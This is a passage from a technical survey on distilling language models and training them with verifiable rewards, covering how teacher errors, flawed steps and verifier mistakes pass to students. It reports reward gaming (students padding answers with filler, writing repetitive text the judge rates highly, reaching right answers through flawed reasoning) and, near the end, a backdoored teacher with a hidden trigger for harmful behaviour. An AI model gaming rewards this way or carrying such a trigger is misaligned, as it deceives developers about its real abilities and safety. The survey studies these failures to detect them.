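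The teacher here was a running average of the student's own past versions, and it could read the correct solution. A stronger model without the solution may do much worse on problems the student fails 16 times, since these are often hard for the teacher too. KDRL tested nearly the same rule with an ordinary teacher, using it only on groups where all the student's answers were wrong, and the improvement was limited. A developer with an external teacher should therefore check whether the teacher can solve such a problem before letting the student imitate it.

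The other option is a fixed schedule, like the falling β that gave the best result in *KDRL*. *SG-OPD* adds some of the teacher's own solutions at the start of training, keeps only those that pass the verifier, and phases them out between steps 30 and 35 of 100. This raised the contest average from 27.6% to 28.6% without the token filter and from 28.8% to 29.5% with it. Shorter and longer schedules did worse, so a developer would probably need to retune the timing for a new student.

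Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, change the form of early imitation instead. They split an expert's solution into steps, show the student the steps so far, and let it reason freely before writing the next one. The reward is the similarity between the student's step and the expert's:

$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

Here M is the number of matching elements and T is the combined length of the two steps. Even if no attempt would solve the problem, some will resemble the expert's step more than others, so GRPO has differences to learn from.

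A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1. The second column averages scores across three contests, using only the scores from 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | Published average | Three contests, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Copying the expert's reasoning | 16.6% | 12.0% |
| Outcome reward | 24.5% | 23.5% |
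| Step similarity | 27.6% | 23.9% |
| Step similarity, then outcome reward | 28.3% | 24.7% |

The published average also includes a single-attempt score for each contest, where one problem can be worth three points. With 32 attempts, the lead over the outcome reward shrinks to 0.4 points, or to 1.2 points when the outcome reward follows. Plain copying lowers the scores in both columns.

In software repair, a model trained with step similarity fixed 14.8% of problems when given the right files, compared with 8.4% for a model another group fine-tuned from the same starting point. The training data also differed, so the method may not explain the whole improvement.

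A step can be very similar to the expert's and still be wrong. Compared character by character, "x = 3" and "x = −3" have a similarity of 0.91. If the expert's step is wrong, the student earns the most reward by repeating the error.

### When the outcome check is wrong

All these methods use the verifier to determine when the student should follow the teacher, so they inherit the verifier's errors. In *SG-OPD*, removing the check on the teacher's early solutions lowered the results to the level of plain distillation.

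Random verifier errors mainly slow learning. Suppose a check rejects a share f₋ of correct answers and passes a share f₊ of wrong ones, regardless of what the student wrote. Every advantage then shrinks by the same factor,

$$1-f_- - f_+$$

With f₋ at 10% and f₊ at 5%, the signal keeps its direction and 85% of its size. Filters are more sensitive to verifier errors, because a single wrong verdict can decide whether the student learns from a whole solution. For example, if a verifier rejects a correct answer because of its formatting, and the teacher also rates that solution lower than the student does, the filter keeps the solution and training pushes the student away from it.

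A teacher's systematic errors can make the outcome reward favour wrong answers. Suppose a developer has the teacher write the answer key to save money, and the teacher treats dependent events as independent. On conditional probability problems, the reward then favours the teacher's wrong answers. Adding the imitation and outcome losses strengthens the error, agreement filters let it through, and steps that lead to it get positive advantages.

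Shifting from teacher to reward can fail badly when the answer key is wrong. If a student solves a problem correctly 16 times, all 16 attempts are marked as failures. The method treats this as a sign that the student needs help, and trains it to imitate a teacher that is reading the wrong solution. A developer can look for such errors by spot-checking the answer key on problems where every attempt fails, especially if most of the attempts agree on one answer.

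Even a correct key doesn't check the steps that lead to the answer.

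## Whether outcome rewards repair flawed steps learned from the teacher

A student that has copied a teacher's errors can later learn to give correct answers, to reason in sound steps, or both. Outcome rewards act directly only on the answers, and most experiments measure only the answers.

### Recovery of accuracy

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports the largest test. The researchers trained OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on deliberately damaged solutions to GSM8K's school-level word problems, then ran GRPO on the same problems with the correct answers.

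The researchers based the errors on six kinds of mistake they had seen the model make: miscalculating, inventing a number, using the wrong operation, putting a valid number in the wrong place, adding a step and leaving one out. A program altered either the first or the last equation in a solution and carried the wrong value through to the final answer. In some versions they restored the right answer after the wrong steps, and in others they attached a wrong answer to correct steps. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the solutions. Six error types, two positions, three combinations of steps and answer, and ten proportions make 360 damaged training sets, plus a clean one.

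The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right.

| Imitation before GRPO | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions damaged, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |
| Eight three-line examples with right sums | – | 60.9% |
| None | – | 35.0% |

Before GRPO, the worst of the damaged sets left the student with almost no right answers, 43.6 points below the clean set. After GRPO, no damaged set was more than about 1.8 points behind the clean one. A problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is correct, so a score of 60.7% means that a single attempt succeeds somewhere between 37% and 61% of the time.

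The three-line examples contained no useful mathematics; one gave 26 as the answer to 655 + 115. They taught the student only where to put its reasoning and its answer, but this worked better than imitating full, correct solutions. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach more than right ones, so much of the gap between 69.3% and 60.9% is probably chance. The evidence that short examples generally work better is stronger, because nearly all the sets of them, with 8 to 256 items, beat every set of full solutions.

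Part of the gain over GRPO alone must come from formatting, because the test accepted only answers in an exact pattern and the model trained without imitation wrote badly formatted solutions. Given 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1%.

The researchers scored only final answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the quality of the steps. Where the planted error made the answer wrong, a student that kept making the error would have failed, so the recovery implies that the error mostly disappeared. But in 120 of the training sets, the right answer came after wrong steps, so a student could recover its accuracy there and still write bad steps.

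Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found a similar but limited tolerance on logic puzzles. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of eight puzzles with reinforcement learning and collected its right and wrong solutions. They then trained fresh copies of the model to imitate either the right solutions or the wrong ones before reinforcement learning. The model produced no right solutions to Sudoku, which left seven puzzles to compare. On six of them, imitating wrong solutions moved the final result in the same direction as imitating right ones.

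In another test, they paired each puzzle with a well-formed solution to a different puzzle. On two of the three puzzles they tried, reinforcement learning then stalled after 60 to 80 updates with hardly any reward. Mismatched solutions teach the student to ignore the problem, so it almost never succeeds and the reward has nothing to reinforce. But a wrong solution to the right problem still shows the student how to use the information it was given. The two tests used different kinds of solution, so they don't isolate the effect of mismatching. Even so, a developer should probably worry more about a bug that pairs problems with the wrong solutions than about scattered arithmetic errors by the teacher.

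The evidence on recovery is narrow. The 361 training sets all used one small model and easy problems, and a correct answer was available for every problem in the reinforcement stage. Neither experiment tests the very different case of a student that learned false beliefs about conditional probability and then trained on verified problems from other topics.

### Why a flawed step can earn reward

Suppose a student must find the expected number of aces in two cards drawn from a full deck. The answer is 1/13 + 1/13 = 2/13, because expected values add whether or not the draws affect each other. If the teacher treated dependent events as independent, the student may wrongly write that the draws are independent and still give the right answer.

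Now suppose the student makes eight attempts. Four reach 2/13, and two of those four contain the false statement. The average reward is 0.5, so GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation gives each attempt with the right answer an advantage of +0.5 and each of the others −0.5. The false statement gets +0.5 in the two successful attempts that contain it, the same as the sound reasoning in the other two.

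Whether the statement becomes more common overall depends on how often it also appears in the four wrong attempts.

| Wrong attempts with the false statement | Average advantage of all attempts with it | Average advantage of all attempts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| 4 | −0.17 | +0.50 |

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the general version. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed attempt, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With standard GRPO and a large group, the expected advantages are

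$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Training with outcome rewards favours sound reasoning, even if nobody checks the steps, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. The argument depends on this condition (α > β). Wen and colleagues assume it holds, but they acknowledge that a model's biases can sometimes lead to the right answer and so be reinforced.

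The penalty on flawed attempts also depends on how much less often they reach the right answer than sound ones. If half the attempts are sound, and sound attempts are right with probability α = 0.9 and flawed ones with probability β = 0.3, flawed attempts get an average advantage of −0.61. If β is 0.88, they get −0.03. Training therefore does very little to discourage a flaw that rarely changes the answer, and chance differences between groups can easily make it more or less common.

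A flaw is also hard to remove if the student has learned it thoroughly. When p is close to zero, flawed attempts get an average advantage close to zero, so progress depends on the student producing a sound attempt, which gets a large positive advantage. If 1% of attempts are sound, only about 8% of groups of eight contain one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a related result, that outcome rewards can fail to teach even very simple chains of steps if the starting model is poor.

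Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the same problem from the student's side. If sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and flawed reasoning does so with probability ε, the expected reward is

$$p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

The student can raise this by reasoning soundly more often, or by getting better at reaching right answers from bad reasoning.

### Soundness after reinforcement learning

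Researchers distinguished between correct answers and correct steps before the current methods existed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded that outcome feedback produces few wrong answers with relatively little labelling, but that feedback on the steps, or something that approximates it, helps when the steps must also be right.

Later measurements suggest that outcome rewards do improve the steps, but leave many flaws behind. Wen and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If D of G attempts pass both tests, the chance that at least one of K randomly chosen attempts is a success is

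$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

The ordinary measure, Pass@K, counts right answers instead. In the example, four of the eight attempts reach the right answer, but two of those four use flawed reasoning, so Pass@4 is 99% and CoT-Pass@4 is 79%.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on Pass@K when it had enough attempts, but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K even with 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems. Some of the gap could arise because the judge was biased against the original model's style, though the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand on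 the hardest problems.

In one training run, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first updates. After 180 steps, the model got nearly every easy training problem right, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws. This is likely because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group is right, so training no longer discourages the remaining flaws.

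Ye and colleagues report a larger improvement, although they argue that outcome rewards are not enough. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of the right answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave before reinforcement learning, and in 8% of those it gave on test problems after training with GRPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 23.4% to 49.9%. If the two rates apply to those benchmarks, right answers with sound reasoning rose from about 17 to 46 per 100 attempts, while those with flawed reasoning fell only from about 6 to 4. Most of the drop in the percentage of flawed answers would then come from the growth in sound ones.

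The average also hides problems on which the reasoning doesn't improve. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines problems that a small model solved in fewer than 10% of its first attempts. With GRPO, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters improved reliably on 26% of these problems. On another 30%, its success rate stayed below 10%, even though it sometimes solved them during training and earned the reward.

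GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind right answers to both groups of problems. The grades rose on the problems the model learned and stayed low on many of the others. One problem was to find the volume of a three-dimensional region, which is 32. The model described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied that area by 1/8 without explaining why, and got 32.

Keeping one correct attempt in every group of eight didn't help with these problems, nor did using larger groups or imitating correct solutions. When training ran longer, success on some of them jumped but accuracy on held-out problems fell, which looks like memorisation. So training may reward a lucky route to the answer many times without making it reliable or sound.

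Sometimes the written steps have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off at each token and forced it to answer. If p_k is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T is the probability after all T tokens of reasoning, the causal importance of the reasoning is

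$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. They also tested whether another model could work out the same answer from the reasoning alone as it could with the question in view.

Outcome rewards lowered causal importance on 19 of 40 puzzle-like tasks and lowered the second measure on 17. On tasks where both measures ended near zero, a copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well. The answer on those tasks doesn't depend on the steps, so α and β in the notation above are nearly equal, and the reward can do almost nothing to correct the steps.

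On eight of these tasks, Yu and colleagues had the model imitate explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without imitation, and the larger sets of explanations also raised final accuracy. On GSM8K, by contrast, the content of the imitated solutions hardly affected accuracy. The two results are compatible because a model can improve at school arithmetic without learning to write steps that it relies on for harder puzzles. Yu and colleagues didn't test flawed explanations, so the benefit may come from having explicit steps to copy rather than from those steps being correct.

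Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a model during reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions written by an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B and trained probes to detect the mistakes from the model's activations. Across 13 checkpoints, AUROC for one type of mistake stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. AUROC for two other types was equally flat. Another probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the answer token, with an AUROC of 0.93, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

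These results suggest that training changed the model's choice of output more than its internal representation of errors. They don't show whether the model's own steps became sounder, because the researchers planted the mistakes themselves. There was also little room for improvement, since probes at the best layer already reached 0.98 in a follow-up with more examples. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study would miss any earlier change.

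### Which inherited errors fade

The theory and the measurements together give a rough guide to what a developer can expect.

| Error learned from the teacher | Likely effect of outcome rewards |
|---|---|
| Changes the answer, and the student sometimes avoids it | Becomes less common |
| Changes the answer, and the student almost never avoids it | Persists until sound attempts turn up |
| Rarely changes the answer on verified problems | Persists or drifts by chance |
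| Helps to reach the right answer on verified problems | Becomes more common |
| Occurs only on topics without a verifier | Persists, unless training on other topics happens to correct it |

The same error can change the answer to one problem and not to another. Suppose the student learns the false claim that two cards drawn without replacement are independent. The claim does no harm when the question asks for the expected number of aces, but it gives 1/169 instead of the correct 1/221 for the chance that both cards are aces. Outcome rewards give the student a reason to drop the claim only if the training set includes questions of the second kind. A developer who suspects a particular error in the teacher should therefore include verified problems on which that error changes the answer, and check that the student gets some of them right.

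### Rewarding the steps themselves

Process rewards score the steps of a solution, with or without its answer. The scores can come from people, from comparison with a reference solution, or from a process reward model, which is trained to judge steps.

In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts reach the right answer but contain the false statement. Penalizing them makes their advantage negative only if the penalty is more than two thirds of the reward for a right answer. With a penalty of 0.2, their advantage is still +0.35, compared with +0.55 for the sound right answers. Once all eight attempts are right and half are flawed, the same penalty gives the flawed ones −0.1 and the sound ones +0.1, whereas an outcome reward alone would give them all zero. A small penalty therefore matters most after the student has learned to get the answer right. In this second case, standard GRPO would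 scale the advantages up to −1 and +1, and would magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes just as much.

Rewarding steps can also lead a model to write more steps instead of better ones. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its steps that matched a reference calculation. The table gives accuracy on the full test set and the share of 45 solutions whose reasoning was free of contradictions, invalid moves and unsupported jumps.

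| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |

According to the abstract, process-only rewards lead to more valid steps, but these figures suggest the opposite. The model trained with process-only rewards also wrote solutions that differed most in length from the reference solutions, and it often repeated steps or contradicted itself. With only 45 solutions, the difference between 22% and 40% could be due to chance, but the difference between 22% and 60% is too large for that. Keeping some reward for the answer seems to have made the reasoning more coherent.

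A process reward model introduces errors of its own. When Ye and colleagues added its scores to the outcome reward, the student learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well. Average accuracy was lower than with plain GRPO for all three models they trained. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for plain GRPO.

They got better results by using the scores only to choose training examples. In their method, the student writes more solutions than training needs. The method ranks the right and wrong ones separately by average step score and keeps the right ones with the highest scores. One version also keeps the wrong ones with the lowest scores, and another picks the wrong ones at random. The better version for each model beat GRPO by 1.8 to 3.0 points. Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers after this training, compared with 8% after GRPO.

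The filter is fairly weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove 50%. This would reduce the share of flawed solutions from 26% to about 18%.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the process reward but limit its influence on wrong answers. They subtract the average process score of the wrong attempts at a problem from the score of each one:

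$$\tilde S_i = S_i - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} S_j$$

where I is the set of wrong attempts. In one wrong solution, the model assumed without justification that four variables were equal, then wrote fluent algebra. Its process score was 0.736, against an average of 0.643 for the wrong attempts, so its bonus shrank to 0.093. A 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 74.9% on MATH-500 with this method, compared with 69.7% for outcome rewards alone. That score counts only final answers, so it doesn't show that the steps became sounder.

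How well a judge finds bad steps depends on what it learned from. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges on ProcessBench, where they must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without them.

| Judge | Labels used in training | Score |
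|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd method | Whether the right answer was still reachable after each step | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human judgements of steps | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Reachability and a stronger model's judgements | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | No training as a judge | 79.4 |
| Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge | Whether the final answer was right | 85.2 |

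Labels based on reachability are easy to produce, because a computer can finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. But a student can often recover from a false step, so reaching the right answer doesn't prove that the step was correct.

Fan and colleagues' judge examines each step before it predicts whether the final answer is right, but it earns reward only for the prediction. This works because finding a wrong step usually helps the judge predict a wrong answer. But when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, the judge loses reward if it finds the flaw and concludes that the answer is wrong. Training may therefore make it less sensitive to the flaws that outcome rewards miss. The judge was also much less accurate on agent tasks, which involve several rounds of actions. On these tasks, it found the first error, or correctly reported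 none, in 49% of cases, up from 44% before training.

Another option is to reward the student for relying on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or their second measure to the outcome reward, and both measures generally improved while accuracy stayed about the same. This method needs no expert solutions, but neither measure tests whether a step is true. A student that consistently relied on the false claim about independent draws, and stated it clearly, could score well on both.

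## Running the safeguards together on a fixed checking budget

Suppose a developer has 10,000 solutions from a teacher and can pay experts to read 1,000 of them. The student will imitate the solutions, so a solution counts as flawed if any step is wrong. On 625 solutions a second teacher gives a different answer, and on another 375 the teachers agree but the first one reports low confidence. The developer writes down a plan before anyone reads anything:

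- Experts read 400 random solutions to estimate the overall error rate.
- They read 400 of the 1,000 flagged solutions, chosen at random. The gate will discard any kind of flagged solution that is wrong more than 25% of the time, the break-even point if a wrong example does three times as much harm as a right one does good.
- They read 200 random solutions that the gate admits, to test it. Admitted solutions from the first 400 count towards the test too, so the developer can't use them to design the gate.
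- Training goes ahead if the 95% interval for the error rate among admitted solutions ends below 5%.

These are plausible results:

| Sample | Read | Flawed | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 3.1%–7.6% |
| Teachers disagree | 250 | 100 | 40% | 34%–46% |
| Low confidence only | 150 | 20 | 13% | 8%–20% |
| Admitted by the gate | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.8%–5.7% |

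The first row rules out training on all the solutions. The next two rows show that the gate should act on disagreement but not on low confidence, so it discards the 625 disputed solutions and keeps the other 9,375 for training.

The 200 test solutions alone are too few to show that the developer can go ahead, because the interval for their flaw rate extends to 5.7%. But 375 of the first 400 solutions also pass the gate, and 10 of those are flawed. Combining the two sets gives 15 flawed solutions out of 575, or 2.6%, with an interval of 1.5% to 4.3%, which is low enough for the developer to go ahead.

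The experts' verdicts also improve the training set directly. The 165 disputed solutions that the experts found correct go back in, and the 35 admitted solutions they found flawed come out. That leaves 9,505 solutions, of which about 210, or 2.2%, are probably still flawed. The other 460 disputed problems can still be used for outcome rewards if their answers are known.

Reading 1,000 random solutions would have given a better estimate of the original error rate (3.7% to 6.5%) but removed only about 50 flawed solutions. Reading all 1,000 flagged solutions would have removed about 300 but revealed nothing about the other 9,000.

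*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for dividing checks when the only aim is a precise estimate. The rule uses a small pilot sample to measure how much results vary within each group, then checks groups with more variation more often, with a minimum rate for every item. Here it would check disputed solutions about 3.3 times as often as unflagged ones. The plan above checks flagged solutions about seven times as often, which makes sense only because the plan also uses those checks to choose the gate and remove errors.

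### The same plan when the errors share a topic

Now suppose 200 of the 10,000 solutions are about conditional probability. The teacher treats dependent events as independent in 150 of them and gets everything else right. The second teacher has the same misconception, and both are confident.

The developer finds 6 flawed solutions in the first 400 checks. The 400 checks of flagged solutions turn up none, so the developer doesn't set up a gate. The last 200 checks turn up 3. The estimate is 9 in 600, or 1.5%, with an interval of 0.7% to 2.8%. This data passes the 5% rule by a wider margin than the first set did, but on conditional probability problems the student will see three wrong solutions for every right one.

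The plan fails because its rule depends only on the average. The problem was visible in the checks, since all nine errors were in conditional probability, which makes up 2% of the data. A developer who had sorted the first six errors by topic could have used the next 200 checks to read every conditional probability solution and still had 200 left for flagged solutions.

Using the first sample this way means it can no longer help test the gate. The last 200 checks would then have to meet the 5% limit alone, which allows at most three flawed solutions. A developer who expects to change the plan partway through should set aside a larger test sample.

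Sorting by topic won't help with a very small topic, because random checks will find at most one or two of its errors, and those will look like ordinary slips.

### What expert checking costs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest figures on how long step-by-step checking takes. Mathematicians judged 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, with three rounds of review. This took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution.

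Checking whole proofs is faster. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs in over 1,000 hours, about 46 minutes per proof, with two graders per problem where possible. *MAADBench* (2026) collects figures from earlier projects on records of AI agents at work. One project spent 84.3 person-hours on 184 records, and another spent about 115 minutes per record, including four rounds of verification.

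Hourly rates vary even more. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) assumes $100 an hour for an expert with graduate-level knowledge, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid $250. *VisualPRM* (2025) paid only about $37 per person-day for graduates to label steps in illustrated problems. The table uses $100 an hour.

| Material | Expert time per item | Cost of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Agent records, cheaper project | 27 minutes | $46,000 |
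| University proofs | 46 minutes | $77,000 |
| Agent records, dearer project | 115 minutes | $192,000 |
| Olympiad solutions, step by step | 150 minutes | $250,000 |

School-level problems should cost far less to check. A single reading of each solution would also cost less than these repeated readings, but experts often disagree. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the project discarded about 15% of its material during labelling, including solutions that got no majority verdict. At that rate, a developer who needs 1,000 usable verdicts would need to budget for nearly 1,200 solutions.

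AI judges are much cheaper, but their quality on easy material doesn't carry over to hard material. The process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench in the earlier comparison scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges pass nearly every step. GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of wrong steps, while GPT-5 caught 79% and wrongly rejected 6% of correct steps. At those rates, if 1% of steps were wrong, only about one in eight of the steps GPT-5 rejected would be wrong. These models are from 2025, so a developer should measure a current judge on the material it will check.

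### Which safeguard catches what

The table compares the seven safeguards on the four kinds of bad guidance. "If the answer changes" means the safeguard can catch only errors that make the final answer wrong.

| Safeguard | Scattered slips | Systematic errors | Confident errors | Correct steps the student can't use | Ground truth needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the teacher's errors | Gives a rate | If results are split by topic | Yes | Only by letting the student finish | Answers or judgements for a sample | Building the test |
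| Random spot checks | Gives a rate | If the topic is large or has its own sample | Yes | No | Judgement of each item drawn | Expert time |
| Confidence signals | Some | Few | No | No | A labelled test set | Little, after testing |
| Gates that test answers | If the answer changes | If the answer changes | If the answer changes | No | A verifier for every problem | Extra teacher solutions |
| Learned deferral | Few | If past cases cover the topic | If past cases cover the topic | If trained on the student's results | Past cases with known answers | Labels and retraining |
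| Several teachers | Most | Only those they don't share | Only those they don't share | No | None to run, a random sample to test | More teachers |
| Outcome rewards | If the answer changes | If the answer changes | If the answer changes | Yes, with enough attempts | A verifier for every problem | Many student attempts |

Someone can also plant errors in a teacher. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which the teacher had a hidden trigger that appeared in some of the training prompts. The student learned to behave harmfully when the trigger appeared but got better at refusing harmful requests without it, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Random checks of the training material can find such cases in proportion to how common they are, but a test after training has to include the trigger to reveal the harmful behavior.

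### When no program can check the outcome

A research plan or a piece of legal advice usually has no reference answer to compare it with and no test suite to run, so outcome rewards and gates that test answers are unavailable. Random checks, disagreement between teachers, confidence signals and learned deferral remain available, but all depend on experts' judgement, either directly or through the labels used to test them.

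That judgement is less reliable than an answer key. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares pieces of professional work, each comparison took experts over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and experts erred independently, 71% agreement would mean each was right about 82% of the time. Checkers with that accuracy would report an error rate of about 21% when the true rate was 5%. Judging whether a step is false is probably easier than choosing the better of two reports, but a developer should check this by having two people read some of the same items.

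An automated grader agreed with the *GDPval* experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. But average agreement can hide a consistent bias. Llama 4 Maverick, acting as a judge, passed 90.2% of the proofs in *QEDBENCH*, while experts passed 67.7%. A student rewarded by such a judge could get full marks for many proofs that experts would fail.

The system in *ProofCouncil* (2026) attempts open mathematical problems and uses an AI critic to check its proofs. In two cases it solved an easier problem than the one intended, and the critic interpreted the question the same way. Only someone who knew the intended meaning could notice the mistake. A formal proof in a language such as Lean lets a computer check the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question.

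Time also limits how much a developer can check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates from the *GDPval* figures that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one, so checking takes about a quarter as long as doing the work. A developer can reduce the review time by splitting the work so that programs check the calculations, code and quotations, and experts read only the argument.

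### When the student learns the teacher's flaws

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied what happens when a student keeps getting closer to an imperfect teacher. They used a 3-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, or oracle. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on a small set of the oracle's summaries, then distilled the teacher into the student on 200,000 documents. They measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out documents.

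When the student made 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's summaries, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This is called teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on documents it hadn't seen.

The effect didn't appear in the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass. With a fixed number of summaries, using fewer documents made the effect worse. Writing two or three summaries per document reduced it. A warning sign that can be checked without an oracle is a bend in the distance from the teacher, which fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes with new summaries but bent away from that line with the fixed set.

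These were small models, and distance from an oracle isn't the same as accuracy. Later experiments show that having the student write new text doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of repetitive solutions rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during on-policy distillation. Once a phrase has appeared many times, the teacher gives a high probability to its appearing again. Sixteen repetitions cut the measured difference between the two models by a factor of 63, so the student's worst text was scored as its closest match to the teacher.

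Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, describe a run whose loss curve looked normal, although by the end 99.4% of answers were cut off at the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit only 2.1% of the time. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the test score might not have raised concern either. But the problem was visible before training, because the teacher already gave its highest scores to long, repetitive answers. Ignoring answers that reached the limit raised average accuracy on four contests from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had first imitated worked solutions gave 16.4%.

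The student can also improve its score by changing the length of its answers. Suppose a wrong solution of 500 tokens has a total advantage of −100, an average of −0.2 per token. Adding 4,500 filler tokens that score about zero brings the average to −0.02. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of padding in one run, and in another the student learned to stop after a safe opening sentence. In both runs, the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

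A student can get worse while its writing still looks normal. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, distilled a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model into a much smaller one on simulated household tasks. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, above the teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

At first the student fixed its own weak decisions faster than it lost good choices that the teacher disliked, but later this reversed. In a parallel run with Qwen models, the average probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. On tasks the teacher never solved, success fell by 27.4 points for the Qwen student and 22.1 for the Gemma student, while success on tasks the teacher always solved hardly changed.

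Stopping early helps, but different tasks peak at different times. For Gemma, success at "look" tasks peaked at update 15 and then fell from 74.2% to 28.0%, while "heat" and "cool" tasks peaked at update 30 and held steady. Gating by the teacher's confidence lowered the Qwen student's final success from 80.7% to 74.1%. Ignoring the teacher wherever it disfavoured an action in a successful attempt, and keeping the probability of such actions from falling too low, raised final success to 91.0%. This method requires checking whether every attempt succeeded.

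### Monitoring during training

Tracking agreement with the teacher takes no extra work, but agreement alone is a poor measure of progress. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the run with the highest success rate had the lowest agreement with the teacher, although it also used about three times as much teacher text as the others. At every checkpoint, a developer should therefore also record accuracy on new random problems by topic, the length and repetitiveness of the answers, and whether the teacher still scores right solutions above wrong ones. If agreement rises while checked accuracy stalls or falls, more imitation is probably doing harm.

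Detecting a stall takes a fair number of checks. With 200 new problems at each checkpoint, chance can produce differences of about eight points between checkpoints. A fall like the Gemma student's, from 82.8% to 73.7%, would barely exceed that. Reusing the same hidden problems at each checkpoint reduces the noise, as long as nobody trains on them.

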